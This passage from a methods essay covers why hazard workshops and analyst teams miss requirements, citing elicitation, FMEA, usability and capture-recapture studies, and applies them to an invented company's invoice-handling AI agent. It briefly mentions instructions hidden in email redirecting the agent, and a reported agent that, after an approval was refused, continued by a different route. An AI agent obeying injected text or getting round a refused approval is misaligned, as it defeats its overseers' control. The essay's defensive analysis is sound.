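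These results are worse for Delphi than those of Dalkey's almanac experiments, in which students with better first answers tended to keep them. Panellists rating goals or untested safeguards have much less reason to resist a wrong median than someone who knows roughly how many telephones Africa had. Few organisers would invent a summary, but an accurate summary can mislead panellists in the same way if the first round was wrong.

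Discussion can correct a bad starting point when people have data to check it against. Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011), in *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, put 72 business students into groups of three, playing a marketing director, a production director and a forecaster. Each student first forecast sales of 20 products alone. The groups then discussed another 20 products and agreed on a forecast for each. All of them started from a chart of past sales and a computer forecast, which was left unchanged for a third of the groups, made 15% too high for another third and made 15% too low for the rest.

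The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales:

| Starting forecast | Error of the start before discussion | Error of the group after discussion | Error of averaged individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 11.4% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| 15% too high | 19.7% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| 15% too low | 17.1% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

Groups that started too low removed about 70% of the extra error, but groups that started too high removed only about a quarter. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to change a forecast that looked good. Discussion was more accurate than averaging in two of the three conditions, but it always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Each condition also had only eight groups. A workshop given an over-optimistic claim about what approvals catch might likewise leave too much of it in place, especially if it has no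 record of past errors to consult.

Participants may also want to please the person asking. In *Yours Is Better!*, Dell and colleagues (2012) ran 450 interviews in Bangalore, showing people two versions of a technology and asking which they preferred. When the two were identical, participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the one they thought the interviewer had developed, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator. Some participants preferred the interviewer's version even when it was obviously worse.

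The difference in status between interviewer and participant was probably larger there than in most company workshops. But a clerk commenting on an approval screen in front of the manager who commissioned it may feel similar pressure. The company could bring in a facilitator with no stake in the design and show its own proposal alongside others without saying who made each one. Anonymous written answers would make it easier to be candid with the manager in the room, but not if participants knew which design the company favoured.

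### What only one person knows

Groups spend most of a discussion on what everybody already knows, even though one argument for holding a discussion is that it brings together what different people know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, the one with the most good points. When the researchers divided up the information so that each member saw only part of the case for that candidate, fewer than a quarter of groups made the same choice, although the members of each group still had all the information between them.

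Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of it, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Communicating by computer instead of in person made no difference to how much unique information groups pooled.

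Part of the reason is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, then:

*probability that somebody mentions it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If p is 0.3, a fact everyone knows comes up in 94% of eight-person workshops, but a fact only one person knows comes up in 30%. At the invented company, everyone knows that somebody has to approve large payments, but perhaps only one person in each workshop knows that the agent's mail account can download files from any web address.

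Comparing results across the workshops then widens the difference. The chance that at least one of the three groups hears about the downloads is 66%, but the chance that at least two do is only 22%. If researchers report only what came up in two or more groups, they will usually drop the downloads and almost always keep the approvals. Approvals make the final list because they were common knowledge, which doesn't show that they are the most important safeguard.

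The experiments were harder for groups than most workshops are, because the researchers arranged the information so that members' first impressions would be wrong. In an ordinary workshop, the commonly known facts may well point to the right answer. The studies are more useful for finding hazards that a workshop left off its list than for judging the ones it included, because a missing hazard is likely to be one that few people know about.

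### Using examples without losing the evidence

Facilitators have good reason to show examples, because most accounts clerks have never seen an AI agent fail. A clerk who doesn't know that text in an email can redirect an agent will not ask for protection against it. Without examples, a workshop could end up with input mostly from IT administrators and little from the people it was meant to include. The priests and retirees in the workshops by Schneiders and colleagues could hardly have designed an agent without an introduction.

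Examples and prompts can also help. In design research that Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph summarise, designers who saw good examples did better than those who saw none or saw deliberately flawed ones. In the fault tree experiments, people took the ignition seriously when it had its own branch, which shows how much a list can help people consider the items on it. Requirements engineers use prompts in this way to recover requirements that stakeholders forget.

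But a facilitator who shows examples should keep prompted answers separate from unprompted ones. Participants can list hazards and safeguards on their own, then add to their lists in a different colour after seeing the examples. The workshop's report can then give both counts. If 3 of the 24 people at the invented company asked for limits on web addresses before the examples and 20 did afterwards, readers would know that most participants accepted the idea once they saw it, though few had thought of it themselves.

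Writing alone first has other advantages. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that people who listed ideas alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people talking in a group, mainly because only one member of a group can speak at a time. Written answers also keep the first speaker from anchoring everyone else. But they don't remove the effect of a briefing everyone has already heard, such as the story of the forged invoice.

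If a facilitator first asks participants to write down which safeguards they prefer, the discussion may turn into counting votes. To bring out what only one person knows, the facilitator could start with a factual question, such as "What can this agent access that other people here may not know about?", and read out every answer before anyone states a preference.

Changing the task in this way tends to work better than warning people. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles and found little research on remedies. It cites a scale of four measures against bias by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers behind the fault tree experiment: a general warning, a description of the bias, personal feedback and extended training. The paper reports that the first three rarely work and that training can be very expensive,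 which makes the large effect in Shepperd's experiment unusual. Fischhoff's alternative is to redesign the task.

Their example is Planning Poker, which many software teams use to estimate how long a job will take. Each person chooses a numbered card, and everyone turns their cards over at once, so nobody can anchor on the first estimate. The method doesn't correct optimism that the whole team shares. The invented company could use it to set the payment limit, as long as the facilitator doesn't suggest a figure first.

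Falconer and colleagues describe another approach: comparing an expert's past estimates with the true values and using the errors to correct new estimates. This requires past estimates of a similar kind, which few companies have for agents. A company could collect some by asking staff to forecast the results of a trial with planted forgeries.

Giving different groups different materials makes the steering visible, as it did in all these experiments, but doesn't remove it. The experiments don't show that varying the materials produces more complete lists. We still have a good reason to vary them, because a safeguard that comes up whatever the opening scenario can't be popular just because of one scenario.

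If the company has the accounts staff all start from a forged invoice and the IT administrators all start from a malicious email, it can't tell whether their answers differ because of their jobs or because of the scenarios. It would be better to split each workshop of eight into two tables of four, and give one table the invoice and the other the email. If all three invoice tables ask for approvals but none of the email tables do, the scenario is the likely cause. If all six tables ask for logs, the request doesn't depend on either scenario, although it could still come from a security guide that everyone has read.

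## What stakeholders leave out

A group can agree on an incomplete list even if nobody steers it, because its members may all leave out the same things. Requirements engineers have studied such omissions in elicitation, which means drawing out what people know or want, usually through interviews or group sessions. In an experiment, they can write a complete description of a small system beforehand and then count how much of the description people find.

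Omissions are also a common complaint in industry. Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, surveyed 14 software organisations in Austria and 74 in Brazil. Each chose its five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements were among the five for 64% of the Austrian organisations and 42% of the Brazilian ones, and in both countries more organisations ranked this problem first than any other. These figures reflect opinions about past projects, so they don't measure how much was missing.

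### What people know but don't mention

People often leave out what they know best. DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software its surveyors use. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then tested new features with them every two or three months. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) describes what researchers learned by spending more than 80 hours following seven surveyors at work, including crawling through storage tanks and driving to remote ports.

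In interviews, surveyors made their job sound simpler than it was. The researchers saw them phone colleagues to discuss problems and ignore the chat function meant for this. The surveyors relied on "gut feeling", kept adapting their plans to the ship, and spent much of their time talking to people on board. They also didn't use the defect-recording tool as its designers had intended, because its menus were inconvenient.

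Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but struggle to put into words. Sporsem and colleagues treat it as an "unknown known", which users have, perhaps without realising it, and developers lack. Nobody tested whether another 80 hours of interviews would have revealed the same things, but the surveyors had plenty of chances to mention them in the workshop and the later tests.

Some tacit knowledge may itself be a safeguard. An accounts clerk at the invented company might phone a supplier whenever an invoice looks odd. If the clerk thinks of this as ordinary work, it won't come up in a workshop about safeguards, and the calls will stop when the agent takes over the invoices.

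Watching people work helps less with conditions they have never experienced. A researcher could follow the clerk for 80 hours without seeing anyone hide instructions for an agent in an email. Such an email has no target until the agent arrives, so the clerk has no habit of guarding against it.

### From a customer's ideas to a written list

Stakeholders also leave out what matters mainly to other people, and whoever writes up the conversation changes what the stakeholders did say. Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) studied both effects in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* They recruited 58 graduate students to act as analysts and examined the work of 30, chosen at random from those who consented.

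Analysts had to plan software for a children's summer camp. One of the researchers played the customer, a camp administrator, after studying about 50 short statements of what the software should do. Each analyst interviewed this customer twice, for 15 minutes each, and then wrote 50 to 60 such statements. On average, only 30% to 38% of an analyst's statements came entirely from the customer's original ideas. Another 54% to 62% added something new to a topic the customer had in mind, and 12% to 20% opened a new topic.

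These percentages show how much an analyst can add, but not how many of the customer's ideas the analysts kept, because they describe the analysts' documents. The emphasis also changed. Administration for campers and their families was the subject of 64% of the customer's statements but only 26% of the analysts'. A report on a workshop about agents may likewise contain many ideas that came from the people who ran it.

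The 30 analysts spoke only to the administrator. All of them wrote statements from the administrator's point of view, but four wrote none from the parents' and two wrote none from the camp workers'.

None of the customer's original statements mentioned security or privacy, although the camp software would hold information about children. Sixteen of the 30 analysts added requirements for either.

Industry has a similar gap. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) reports that Elahi and colleagues (2011) surveyed 374 people at 237 companies in China and found that companies often don't ask about security requirements early on and mostly deal with them while writing the software. Analysts also tended to collect these requirements without consulting known vulnerabilities, though many companies followed security standards and considered common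 past attacks. Palomares and colleagues conducted interviews at 12 Swedish companies and found that meetings and workshops were the most popular way to gather requirements, except in small projects. Participants in those sessions can easily agree on a list of requirements that omits security if nobody has raised it yet.

### What 88 analysts found and missed

*Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) combined 14 quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without fully random assignment) involving 134 participants, mostly master's students in Madrid. The participants planned software for an unfamiliar battery recycling plant or a familiar messaging app.

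The researchers first listed everything an analyst could find out, which came to 51 elements for the recycling plant and 54 for the messaging app. An element could be a requirement, a concept or a step in a process. In most of the studies, each participant spent 30 minutes interviewing someone trained to answer from this list, then had 90 minutes to write a report. The researchers checked which elements appeared in the report.

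An element's visibility is the share of analysts who reported it. A visible element is one that at least half of them found, and a hidden element is one that fewer found. Aranda and colleagues left elements too close to half undecided. Here are some results for the recycling plant:

| Element | Analysts who reported it (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Batteries | 85 |
| Machines | 84 |
| Separating the batteries | 81 |
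| Metals | 66 |
| Automatic stop for the separator when a bin is full | 42 |
| Automatic stop for the crusher when its bin is full | 34 |
| Incineration | 13 |
| Mercury | 7 |
| Entering the collection note for waste vats | 1 |

Most analysts reported that the plant extracts metals, but very few named mercury. Mercury is poisonous, so anyone choosing safeguards for the plant would need that detail.

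Excluding the separate list of requirements, 17 of the plant's 36 concepts and steps were visible and 16 were hidden. For the messaging app, only 6 of 26 were visible and 12 were hidden, even though the participants knew such apps well. About half of the analysts reported that users can accept a contact request, but rejecting a request and asking to delete a contact were both hidden. Perhaps people describe how a system works when everything goes smoothly and forget about refusing and removing things.

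The visible elements clustered around a central one, such as the battery or the message. Aranda and colleagues hypothesize that analysts start with the most important element and move on to related ones, but have trouble reaching those less closely related. This would explain why interviewing more people in the same way often produces the same list.

In their example, two analysts each find 40% of the elements. Together they have found 40% if they found the same ones and 80% if they found entirely different ones. The average score per analyst is 40% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If findings were independent and every element equally easy to find, the pair would find 64% on average (1 − 0.6²). When some elements are more visible than others, the total falls towards 40%, because the second analyst mostly finds what the first already has.

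Adding more analysts uncovers the most hidden elements only very slowly. Only one of the 88 analysts reported the collection note, so a random group of ten would include that person about 11% of the time.

Whether analysts found an element also depended on the session. For 27 of the plant's 51 elements, the share of analysts who found them differed between studies by more than chance would explain. None of the 37 analysts in two studies reported manganese, but 7 of 14 in another did. So when two groups both omit something, that doesn't show it is always hard to find.

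### What gets lost in the written report

The interviews might have produced incomplete reports because analysts asked the wrong questions. To test this, Aranda and colleagues removed the interview for 24 participants, who instead heard a recording that described the whole system. The recording lasted just under seven minutes, and participants had 20 minutes to replay any part of it. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the system.

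| System | Elements in the written report | Elements in the questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling plant (14 people) | 56% | 67% |
| Messaging app (10 people) | 35% | 71% |

For the messaging app, reports averaged 35% whether they were based on the complete recording or on interviews. For the recycling plant, the recording raised the average from 42% to 56%. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the report, because analysts learn more than they write down.

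People who use messaging apps may also have answered many of the questionnaire's questions from general knowledge rather than from the recording. This would fit the larger gain for the familiar system, which was 36 points compared with 11 for the other. However, the groups were small, and the two systems differed in other ways.

Either way, asking questions drew out information that the reports lacked. The invented company could test this with little effort by asking participants after each workshop what the agent can reach, who could stop it and what would happen if an approver said no. It could then compare the answers with the facilitator's notes before the analysts start naming themes. But even with both a complete description and a questionnaire, the participants in the experiment missed about 30% of the elements.

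### Whether experience or an outsider helps

Many of the organisations surveyed by Kalinowski and colleagues blamed missing requirements on a lack of qualifications, experience or knowledge of the field. The experiments give this explanation less support. Aranda and colleagues compared analysts with up to one year of experience, two to four years, and five years or more, and found that all three groups saw much the same elements. Only 19 participants had worked with requirements for five years or more, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

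In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo report an earlier controlled experiment on whether knowing the field helps interviewers. Master's students each interviewed someone about a familiar problem and an unfamiliar one, and later repeated the task with two new problems. Neither run alone showed a significant effect, but together they showed that students found slightly more when they knew the field. The person interviewed and the student's interviewing experience each mattered at least as much, which makes the evidence on experience mixed.

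Knowledge of a field may help most by improving the questions people ask. In a study of 58 students by Hadar and colleagues, those who knew the field asked more specific questions, while the others mostly asked general ones. But people who know a field may also assume answers instead of asking. Some researchers have therefore included people who know nothing about it, hoping they will ask about what everyone else takes for granted.

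Niknafs and Berry found that brainstorming teams of computer science students produced more ideas when they included someone ignorant of the field. In another of their experiments, four company developers and four outsiders produced similar numbers of ideas, but the outsiders were better at finding new ones. Kristensson and colleagues compared 19 ordinary users of mobile services with 12 professional developers and 16 computer science students. The users' ideas were more original and valuable, but harder to put into practice.

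Niknafs repeated the student experiment and analysed both runs together, with 40 teams in all, and the results weakened the case for inviting an outsider. Aranda and colleagues report that, in this analysis, the mix of knowledge had no significant effect on the number of ideas of any kind, including relevant and innovative ones. But in their summary table they still describe teams with at least one outsider as more effective, so the finding isn't entirely clear. A company might reasonably invite an outsider, but it shouldn't treat the list as more complete just because one was there.

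An outsider with expertise in another field is probably a better choice than one who just knows little about the work. A security tester may know nothing about matching invoices to orders, but is more likely than the accounts staff to ask what happens if an email contains instructions.

### Forgetting one's own objectives

The people discussed so far were trying to learn about a system that somebody else understood. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested something that ought to be easier, which is saying what you want yourself. Business students wrote down all their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

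| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, people left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship group did no better, even though they were making the decision at the time, had a week to think, received a reminder and could consult others.

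Several days later, the internship group rated the objectives they had forgotten almost as highly as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. An objective that the researchers added as a check, and that no student had mentioned, averaged only 2.9. Some people may have ticked reasonable-sounding objectives simply because they saw them, but these ratings make that unlikely to explain the results. Among the executives choosing a business school, 35% hadn't listed the objective they later ranked first.

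The same thing happened at Seagate Software in the 1990s, when Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about what the new company should achieve. He used prompts and let them correct their lists afterwards. The executives agreed that the combined list of 39 specific objectives represented the company's aims, but on average each had mentioned only 36% of them. No objective came from all 12, and only one executive mentioned any objective for society, although Keeney's prompts covered that topic.

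Participants have the final say on what they value, but these results show that they can't be relied on to list all of it. Accounts staff may think it important that suppliers can dispute a payment, even if they don't mention it. The Seagate result is also encouraging for workshops, because combining separate lists produced a much fuller list than any single executive had.

### Which prompts recover omissions

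Stakeholders state more requirements when asked specific questions than when asked general ones. Browne and Rogich used three types of interview to ask 45 people with computing experience what an online grocery shop should do. According to Aranda and colleagues, the most abstract interview, with questions such as "Who uses the system?", produced the fewest requirements. Questions closer to the task, such as what customers would want the system to do, produced more. But those requirements didn't cover significantly more categories, so the more specific questions mainly added detail.

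Pitts and Browne used the same grocery shop with 54 working analysts. After an open interview, some analysts used general questions and others used "procedural" prompts, specific questions designed to get around common limits in people's thinking. The procedural prompts produced more requirements, in more categories and with more detail in each.

A good set of questions can also make up for inexperience. Agarwal and Tanniru asked 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners to find out how people decide where to invest money. Students who based their questions on an existing model of business decisions found out more than practitioners who asked whatever they liked.

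Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, measured how much different requests recover. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average and then received one of six requests to add more:

| Request | Objectives added, on average | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
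| Warning that people usually miss over half; add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

Workshops usually close with the question "Have we missed anything?", which is most like the request in the first row. Four in five students given that request added nothing to their lists, while similar students given a warning added nearly three objectives each. Silence at the end of a workshop is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

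With every request that included the warning, students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones, which suggests that a high target didn't lead them to invent trivial objectives. Students who were asked to add nine objectives added fewer than five on average, so most weren't just filling the quota. They ended up with about 11 objectives, fewer than the 15 or so that students in the earlier internship study had ticked.

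The warning worked much better here than a similar one in the fault tree experiment, perhaps because the business students had to write down more objectives instead of only estimating how much was missing. A facilitator should therefore ask for a number of additional hazards instead of just saying that the list may have gaps.

Prompting people with categories of objectives had mixed results. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed their objectives freely and then considered five categories. The second step increased the number of relevant objectives they found by about 30%, though some of this gain may have come from having a second try. Business students who had categories from the start wrote longer lists than students without any help, but missed just as many objectives on the master list.

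Seeing examples led students to miss more objectives. One group of business students started with four sample objectives: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of core marketing teaching. They later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. Three of the four samples were about status, so they may have kept the students thinking about that type of objective.

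Bond and colleagues asked students why they had left objectives off their own lists. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers also found that people's objectives bunched into one or two categories. The researchers overstate this pattern because they ranked each person's categories by the number of objectives in them, so the top category would have looked unusually full even if people had listed objectives at random.

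They advise groups to have each person write a list alone and then try to double it before the discussion starts. The group's list should include every objective that anyone wrote, with duplicates merged. For the invented company, this would mean asking each participant who has listed five hazards to find five more before anyone speaks.

### What these studies predict for AI agents

If people think about agents as they did about batteries and messages, workshop participants will identify the hazards closest to the scene they picture. The invented company's participants picture an agent paying an invoice, so they think of payments, approvals and refunds. Downloading files has little to do with that scene, even though the same mailbox makes both the payment and the downloads possible.

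Stakeholders are also likely to leave out refusals. They may specify how the agent asks for approval but forget to say what it must do when the answer is no. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues encountered this problem when an agent stopped asking and continued by a different route.

Participants will probably also leave out informal checks that the agent replaces, attacks they have never seen, and harm to people who aren't at the workshop. The IBM developers' lack of attention to wider harms fits the last omission, although their questionnaire may have contributed. Workshops should ask about security separately, since 14 of the 30 analysts planning the summer camp software mentioned neither security nor privacy.

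The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to agents, because they depend on a complete reference list. Aranda and colleagues could say that an analyst had found 42% of the information about the recycling plant because they had written the plant's description themselves. Nobody has a complete list of an agent's hazards. A workshop that finds 20 of the 40 hazards on a consultant's list has found half of the list, but only a quarter of the hazards if the agent has 80.

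Even the lists of objectives had gaps. In the first business school study, students each wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that weren't on the master list, and the researchers added three popular ones to the next version. The 39 Seagate objectives came only from the 12 executives, so the 36% that each mentioned is a share of what the group thought of, and the true share was lower if all 12 missed something.

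It is also unclear whether workshops on agents miss more or less than people did in these experiments. Several people talking for two hours may uncover more elements than one student did in a half-hour interview. But the person answering the student knew every element, and the business students could recognise their own objectives when they saw them. Prompts in a workshop can't draw out knowledge that no participant has. The experiments also counted every element equally, but a single missing hazard could cost the invented company more than all the others combined.

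The company can still make a complete list of the tools, accounts and folders that the agent can use, because its IT administrators can extract them from the system's settings. Participants could then say, for each item, what the agent could do with it by mistake, what an attacker could make the agent do with it, and who would notice. They would miss some answers, but the list would include the mail account's ability to download files even if nobody remembered it.

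## How far separate teams find the same things

A company without a complete list of an agent's hazards can have two teams analyse the agent separately and compare their lists. If each list contains many valid hazards that the other lacks, neither is complete. If the lists are nearly the same, the teams may have found almost everything, or both may have found the easy hazards and missed the same hard ones.

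### Two hospital teams and one process

In 2009, researchers recruited staff from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust to look for ways that treatment with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, could go wrong. Fourteen people took part, in two teams that worked separately. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes their method, which aerospace and car companies also use. A team maps a process step by step, lists the possible failures at each step, scores each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection, and then recommends changes.

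Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises what each team produced. The last column below divides the items in common by all the different items on the two lists:

| What the teams listed | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |

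The recommendations, the closest equivalent to safeguards, overlapped least. If the trust had used only the first team, it would have missed 30 recommendations from the second. The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most urgent. Some of these differences may reflect differences in how the two hospitals work.

Both teams described the same main steps, such as prescribing the drugs and monitoring the patient. A report that listed only those steps would have shown almost perfect agreement. Workshops on AI agents usually report their results at about this level of detail, with headings such as "logs" or "limited permissions", which can hide similar differences.

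### Evaluators who watched the same recordings

In a usability test, people try out a product while an evaluator notes the problems they run into. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 different problems. Of these, 20% were reported by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Agreement was better on severe problems, where 41% were found by all four and 22% by only one, but a company with a single evaluator could still easily have missed something important.

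Everyone had watched the same recordings, so the differences came from the evaluators. *The evaluator effect*, a later review of eleven studies by Hertzum and Jacobsen, found similar disagreement among novices and experienced evaluators. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, reports in *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

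Part of that range may come from how researchers decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. For example, counting two accounts of a confusing payment page as one problem gives a higher overlap than counting them as two. Only one of the studies compared in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* defined how its researchers made this decision.

### When researchers have a list to check against

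Comparing two teams' lists shows which items only one team found. To identify what both missed, researchers need a reference list from another source.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE, a Microsoft technique for finding security threats (*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, 2015). The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, looks up which kinds of threat apply to each part, and works through checklists of specific threats.

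Ten teams of master's students, 41 people in all, applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. They spent an average of 25 hours on it. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 81%. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team reported, averaged 36%. It ranged from 8 of 60 threats in one team to 53 of 55 in another, with a median of about 26%.

The missed threats were all on the checklists the students had been told to use, so most teams overlooked more than half of a list they already had. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and thought the number of threats had overwhelmed them. Pooling the teams' lists would greatly reduce these omissions. One team missed only two of the threats that applied to its analysis, so the ten teams together can have missed only a few.

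Four more teams took part a year later, with similar precision (0.76) and recall (0.31). The instructions asked them to write security requirements for login and access control before using STRIDE. All four neglected the login requirements and assumed that some kind of login existed. None of their access rules mentioned deleting information, which most of the analysts studied by Aranda and colleagues also missed in the messaging app. Comparing the four teams' lists would not have revealed either omission, because every team made both.

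After using STRIDE, the teams wrote much more thorough login requirements, which included time limits on sessions and monitoring for suspicious logins. This was also their second look at the problem, which may explain some of the improvement.

The technique a team uses can also influence which threats it finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority ones. Two teams that use the same technique may therefore agree partly because it directs them to the same threats.

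Some reference lists come from the same teams that researchers want to check. For example, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, by people and by language models, about which publications belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 eligible publications, 84 appeared in all nine sets and seven appeared in only one. None was missing from all nine, but only because somebody had to pick a publication before anyone could confirm that it was eligible. The list of 93 usability problems has the same limitation.

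### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't seen by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small.

The same method, called capture-recapture, works on lists. Suppose team A finds n₁ items, team B finds n₂, and m items are on both lists. Team B has found m/n₁ of team A's items. If it has found the same share of all the items that exist, N, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives:

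*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose two teams at the invented company list 12 and 10 safeguards, with 8 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 needed safeguards. Together, the teams have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so only one seems to be missing. With lists this short, chance alone could move the estimate by about two.

The hospital teams' lists of failures look much less complete. The formula gives a total of about 147 failures (50 × 50 / 17), of which the teams found 83.

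Everything depends on the assumption that team B is as good at finding the items team A missed as those it found. This is false if some items are easier to find than others. Suppose the agent needs 30 safeguards. Half are obvious, and each team lists any one of them with probability 0.8. The other half are obscure, and the probability is 0.05. On average:

| | Obvious safeguards | Obscure safeguards | Total |
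|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| On each team's list | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| On both lists | 9.6 | 0.04 | 9.64 |
| On neither list | 0.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

The formula gives 12.75 × 12.75 / 9.64, or about 17. The teams have found about 16, so the company would conclude that they missed one safeguard when they missed 14. The error comes entirely from some safeguards being more obvious than others, since the teams in this example worked independently, without copying each other or sharing a briefing. If their judgments were also correlated, the estimate would usually be even lower.

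For two equally capable, independent teams, the size of the error follows a simple rule:

*estimate ≈ N / (1 + c²)*

Here c is the standard deviation of the items' probabilities of being found, divided by their mean. In the example, c² is 0.78, and 30/1.78 is about 17. The estimate is right only if c is zero, which means every item is equally easy to find. Among the 88 analysts of the recycling plant, the number who reported an element ranged from 1 to 85, so c was far from zero.

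Teams with different specialities can produce the opposite error. Suppose 15 of the 30 safeguards concern payments and 15 concern computer access. Accounts staff list each payment safeguard with probability 0.8 and each access safeguard with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are reversed for IT administrators. On average, each team lists 15 safeguards and the two lists share only 4.8, so the formula gives about 47 safeguards instead of 30.

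The invented company's workshops have both problems. Their members have different jobs, which pushes the estimate up, and they are all likely to miss obscure hazards, which pushes it down. We can't tell from the lists alone which effect is stronger.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. If an analyst decides that only 5 of the 8 shared safeguards are the same, the estimate rises from 15 to 24. Grouping everything about recovery under "undo" would lower the estimate. Whoever matches the safeguards should therefore set the rules before seeing the totals.

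### How the estimates did in software inspections

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. Several inspectors separately list the defects they find, and the engineers use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defects remain.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues checked such estimates against known totals. They used eight versions of requirements documents with 15 to 29 defects each, which six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The defects were real mistakes made during the documents' development, which researchers had put back in. Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on, and calculated the estimate each group's findings would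 have produced.

These are the median errors for small groups:

| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between inspectors or defects | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors are better than others | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are easier to find (the "jackknife" estimator) | −52% | −28% |

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) point out in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* that, with two inspectors, the estimator in the middle row is the same as the simple formula. For a document with 29 defects, an error of −45% means an estimate of about 16. The jackknife allows for the problem in the example of obvious and obscure safeguards, but it did worst with two inspectors because two lists contain too little information about which items are hard to find.

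Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and recommended the jackknife for four or more. The estimates were usually too low, but raising them to compensate didn't work with two or three inspectors because the shortfall varied too much from document to document.

Even a poor estimate can improve a decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections by two people and found that Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small samples, led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again. The invented company could likewise use its estimates to decide whether to keep looking for missing safeguards. A high estimate would be a good reason to continue, though an estimate that only one is missing would be a weak reason to stop.

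Three workshops would give the company only three lists, fewer than Briand and colleagues considered enough. If all 24 participants first wrote lists alone, the company would have 24 lists. The forged invoice would still influence all of them, and an obscure hazard might not be on any of them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents and found that the method can work, but can also fail without its output showing it.

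### When new sessions stop adding themes

Researchers who interview people often stop at thematic saturation, the point at which new sessions add few or no new themes. *Overcoming Challenges in Implementing Condition Monitoring Services* reports that its 13 expert interviews reached saturation, since the last three added no new themes.

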